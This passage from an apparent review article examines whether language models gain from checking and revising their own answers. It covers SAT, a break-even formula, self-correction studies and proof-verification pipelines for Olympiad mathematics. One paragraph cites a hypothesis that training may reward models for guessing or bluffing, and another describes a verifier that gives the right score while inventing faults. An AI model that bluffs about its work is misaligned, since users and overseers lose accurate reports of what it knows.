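Choosing a large second model instead of a small one added about 0.03, while choosing one from a different family added about 0.01. This result comes from one model on one set of questions, and the method needs training and access to activations, which chatbot users do not have. But like Song's results and the joint-error formula, it suggests that the second model's quality matters more than its difference from the first.

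## When checking is easier than answering

A model checking its own answers has the most trouble when judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take a while, but checking 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

Self-checking often relies on the assumption that answers are generally easier to check than to find. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes it to the amount of search needed to find an answer. A program that can check answers can also find them by testing candidates one by one, but it may have to test a great many. P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved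 quickly.

### A formula and a fact

Logic formulas show the gap clearly. Take this one, which has three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

In the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. Twenty variables have over a million possible assignments, but checking one assignment takes a single pass through the clauses.

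Suppose a model proposes that x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. Substituting these values shows that they satisfy the first two clauses but not the third, whose parts are both false. Knowing which clause failed also helps the model fix its answer, because x₁ or x₃ has to change. Making x₁ false satisfies all three clauses.

A bare fact, such as the year of a minor treaty, can't be checked by substitution. Without a source to consult, the model must rely on the same weights that produced the answer. Rereading an image is similar, which helps explain why small models accepted most of their own wrong answers about medical images.

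Recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could give the right answers themselves. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models lost much more of their ability to recall the invented facts than to recognize them.

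This advantage seems to depend on how well a model has learned a fact. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize the answer when little had been written about an event, and could do both when it was well covered. They were clearly better at recognizing answers than recalling them only for events between these extremes.

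The researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject, because its weights already favour them. Recognition also failed when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when checking.

An answer that is easy to check in theory can still be hard for a particular model to check. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that most of the models it tested could use their own checks to improve on grade-school mathematics, but not on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The models that did improve on Sudoku raised their accuracy by 50% to 300% of its original value. The paper suggests that the models' training had included plenty of examples of mathematics being checked, but not of Sudoku being checked.

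Lu and colleagues studied nine tasks and found that checking helped most on the mathematical and logical ones. But models gained little from checking their own answers on any task. One reason may be that newer models already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

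### The break-even condition

When a model revises its answers after checking them, it can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be its initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers it repairs, and q the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy after revision is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)r.

Subtracting a gives the change, (1 − a)r − aq. Accuracy therefore rises only if

(1 − a)r > aq,

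or equivalently, if a is below r / (r + q). This is the calculation behind the 73% limit for Thought-ICS, the step-by-step revision method described earlier.

The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets better, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. At 50% accuracy, r only has to be larger than q. At 80%, it has to be more than four times as large as q, and at 95%, more than 19 times as large.

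Stronger models may also repair a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because their remaining errors are the hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 and a Claude model repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. At DeepSeek's rate, revision can add at most one percentage point, and it lowers accuracy if it turns more than about 1.1% of the right answers into wrong ones.

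The share of its errors that a model detects does not determine the share it repairs. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but repaired only 26.8%. The Claude model detected 10.1%, so it must have repaired many errors it had not detected.

### Why early gains disappeared

The best-known negative result on self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer, then answered again using the review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had stopped the revision as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

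Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The table shows accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K), commonsense multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The last column gives accuracy after two rounds.

| | No revision | Revision with the answer key | Revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
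| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If revision stops once the answer is right, q is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however poor the model's judgment is. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so even a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half its errors in two rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors when the answer key was used to decide when to stop.

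GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA was probably due more to the prompt than to checking itself. The wrong options often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards a different option. They also tried three more neutral review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo. After one round, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%. This test had only 200 questions, so the smallest drop was a single question. The experiments are stronger evidence that revision failed to help than that it seriously harmed the better models.

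The same paper shows that revision can also produce false gains when the first prompt leaves out part of the task. In an earlier study, revision raised scores from 44% to 67% on a writing task with required content, but the review prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

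### Newer results, task by task

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues reported more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026). They tested five models on six benchmarks: SAT, two sets of difficult questions and three word games. Averaged over the models, revision without an answer key significantly improved performance on every benchmark.

The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The columns for repaired and spoiled answers show percentages of all questions, so the change in accuracy is the repaired percentage minus the spoiled percentage.

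| Model | SAT accuracy | Repaired / spoiled | BBEH accuracy | Repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 27.8% → 26.5% | 8.5 / 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 39.0% → 42.8% | 7.0 / 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6 / 0.4 | 42.0% → 47.8% | 15.5 / 9.8 |
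| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 / 0 | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0 / 2.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's results show how the break-even condition separates the two tasks. The model first solved 177 of the 234 formulas. When it revised its answers, it corrected 42 of the 57 wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong, so a = 0.756, r = 0.737 and q = 0. The left side of the condition, (1 − a)r, is then 0.18 and the right side is zero.

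On the 400 BBEH questions, Haiku corrected 51 of its 260 wrong answers (r = 0.196) and changed 53 of its 140 right answers to wrong ones (q = 0.379). Accuracy therefore fell by two questions, or half a percentage point. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below 34.1%, and Haiku's was 35%.

A low starting accuracy can also make a poor checker look useful. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%. It had so few right answers to lose that correcting 12% of its wrong ones outweighed the losses. These rates are close to what a model would produce by ignoring its first answer and guessing again.

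Stav and colleagues then examined which kinds of tasks benefit from revision. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy it was to verify answers in each of BBEH's 23 tasks. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with these ratings, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. The gain's correlation with how much reasoning a task required was 0.54.

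Verifiability only roughly predicts how much a given task gains. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles that the judges rated below average for verifiability, though the puzzles require a lot of reasoning. Bracket matching, rated the easiest task to verify, gained only 3.1 points. Film recommendation, rated low for both verifiability and reasoning, lost 4.3 points. The correlation between verifiability and gain is also weaker for some models than for the average, at 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

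Some of the improvement on SAT may come from the prompts. The first prompt asks for an assignment that satisfies every clause, while the second also tells the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt added no information about the problem, but it did add a method. They did not test a first prompt with the same instructions, or give the model as many tokens for a single attempt. The low rate of spoiled answers is more plausibly due to the task itself, since a correct assignment satisfies every clause however often the model checks it.

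### One model as solver and grader of proofs

Mathematical proofs are less clear-cut than formulas. A reader can check a proof line by line without knowing how to find it, but has to judge whether each step follows. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, applied self-examination to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In each run, the same model wrote the proofs and checked them, without code or web search. The procedure is:

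1. **Solve.** The prompt asks for a rigorous proof and tells the model to present partial results instead of guessing if it cannot finish.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its draft and continues working on it.
3. **Verify.** The model reads the proof as an Olympiad grader and writes a report of its faults.
4. **Review the report.** An optional step removes faults that are not real.
5. **Revise.** The model corrects the proof using the report, then returns to step 3.
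6. **Accept or reject.** A proof must pass the verifier five times to be accepted. If serious faults persist, the program rejects it and can start again.

The verifier is prompted to act as a "verifier, NOT a solver" and must only look for faults, without correcting errors or filling gaps. This could stop it from completing a weak argument itself and then approving it, though Huang and Yang did not test the instruction separately.

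The verifier sorts faults into critical errors and justification gaps. A critical error is a false statement or invalid inference that breaks the argument, such as subtracting one inequality from another as if this were always allowed. The verifier then skips every step that depends on the error but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier treats the step as true and continues, so one report can cover the whole proof.

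Requiring five passes protects against a verifier that misses errors at random. If it overlooks a particular error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the error gets through all five only 0.2% of the time. If the verifier overlooks it every time, five checks are no better than one. The rule also rejects more sound proofs than a single check would. With a 10% chance of false rejection per check, only 59% of sound proofs would pass all five.

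Huang and Yang report that their verifier rarely missed critical errors and usually caught those it missed when run again, but they did not measure its error rates.

### How much comes from extra computation

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems, and Huang and Yang put its score at about 85.7%. Without it, the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions. Even these lower scores are better than those from single attempts, because the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the one it considered best, which people then graded.

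MathArena ran Huang and Yang's pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition held after they had released their code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. That would have moved Gemini from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants.

The pipeline takes at least seven model calls for each accepted proof: one to solve the problem, one to improve the solution and five to verify it. Each revision adds more calls, and the program may need several runs. Since the baseline used 32 full attempts per problem, the pipeline's advantage does not come simply from making more than one attempt. The pipeline could also keep working on one proof, while each baseline attempt started from scratch.

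Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call, and it nearly always ran out in the first step. The second step gave it another 32,768, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement there, before any verification. Some of the gain therefore comes from letting the model continue. The paper doesn't test how much the verifier adds, which would require giving the model the same number of tokens to extend and rewrite its proof without any fault reports.

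In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses, but a simple vote over the same number of responses reached 88.2%. Voting doesn't work well for proofs, since two sound proofs of the same statement can look completely different. A verifier at least gives the program a way to choose among them.

All three models failed on the sixth Olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that no tile in a grid can cross a boundary. Huang and Yang suggest that such combinatorial reasoning is still a significant obstacle, even with repeated checks.

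### A separate verification step

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research, has a similar design. A generator writes a solution and a verifier reads it. The verifier can approve the solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator to start over (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*). If no solution passes within a set number of attempts, Aletheia reports failure.

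Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* why they used a separate verifier. When they showed a model its final solution without the reasoning that led to it, and prompted it suitably, the model noticed flaws it had missed while writing. They offer two possible reasons. Training may reward models for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may mislead the model by making a wrong solution seem more probable. The second reason fits the evidence on visible drafts, but the paper tests neither.

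Their comparison controls more fully for computation. Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think used the same underlying model, and Aletheia scored higher on 30 Olympiad-level problems than Deep Think did at any amount of computation tested, even when Deep Think used more. Aletheia scored 95.1% without internet access, while Deep Think reached about 90%, a gap equivalent to one and a half problems. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems, and these scored 98.3%.

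Approval by the model's own checker was a much less reliable sign of correctness on research problems. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, with a weaker underlying model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. It returned 212 solutions. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them and found 137, or 68.5%, fundamentally flawed.

The verifier may have filtered these problems better than that figure suggests. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia returned no correct solution for 625 problems. It returned a flawed solution for 137 of these, or 22%. Flawed solutions outnumbered correct ones because correct solutions were so rare to begin with. Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 relied on an interpretation of the problem that Erdős had not intended. A verifier that interprets the problem the same way as the generator is unlikely to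 detect this error.

*Turing Agent* (2026) reports that mathematical agents now commonly write, criticize and revise in cycles. It distinguishes review by a language model from formal proof checking, where a program verifies every step. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an early system that used the same model to write and check proofs in separate contexts. Even though the contexts were separate, the verifier often missed subtle flaws in the model's proofs.

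They then divided the check into stages. The verifier first compares the problem statement word by word with the original, to catch proofs of an easier problem, and checks the citations and overall structure. It then examines the reasoning step by step. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, this version accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts confirmed all 17.

This is encouraging for self-examination, but with only 17 cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are flawed could be as high as about 16%. The paper does not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. Citation checks also use outside evidence, and An and colleagues did not measure how much each stage contributed.

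### Training a model to check itself

These pipelines leave the model's weights unchanged. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) responds to a failure of that approach. A model prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct even when a trained verifier easily found flaws.

Researchers had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults, so the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. Using the second checker's judgments to train the verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that same checker, from 0.85 to 0.96.

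The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If s is the trained verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score, and m the quality of its written assessment, the reward for a properly formatted reply is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

A worthless proof earns nothing if the generator's self-assessment rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the assessment reports the failure and explains it. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The scoring therefore rewards the generator for reporting its errors, and rewards it more for fixing them first.

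After training, the generator usually identified real problems in the proofs it could not complete. With up to 16 rounds of revision and 64 checks per proof, it solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The prompted pipeline also solved five Olympiad problems, but it used different underlying models, so comparing the two results does not show how much the training helped.

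*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports a cleaner comparison, in which copies of three small Qwen2.5 models were trained either to solve math problems or to judge their own solutions. The table shows how accurately the trained copies then judged another model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
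| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems barely improved checking in the smallest model and made the middle one worse at it, but training them to check also improved their problem-solving. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the models trained only to check scored within 1.5 points of those trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its solve-trained counterpart. The advantage in checking nearly disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the study did not test larger ones.

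After training, the verdicts were also more useful for choosing between answers. Using the smallest model's own verdicts to adjust a majority vote changed accuracy by −3.6 to +0.2 points before the model learned to check, and by 0 to +3.4 points afterward. The largest gain was on a set of 30 problems, so it amounts to one more right answer.

Prompting alone does not produce this kind of improvement, and a better prompt might not have either. Both methods relied on correct labels during training, which came from an answer key in one case and initially from experts in the other. The training may have taught the models something new about recognizing errors, rather than just how to use an ability they already had.
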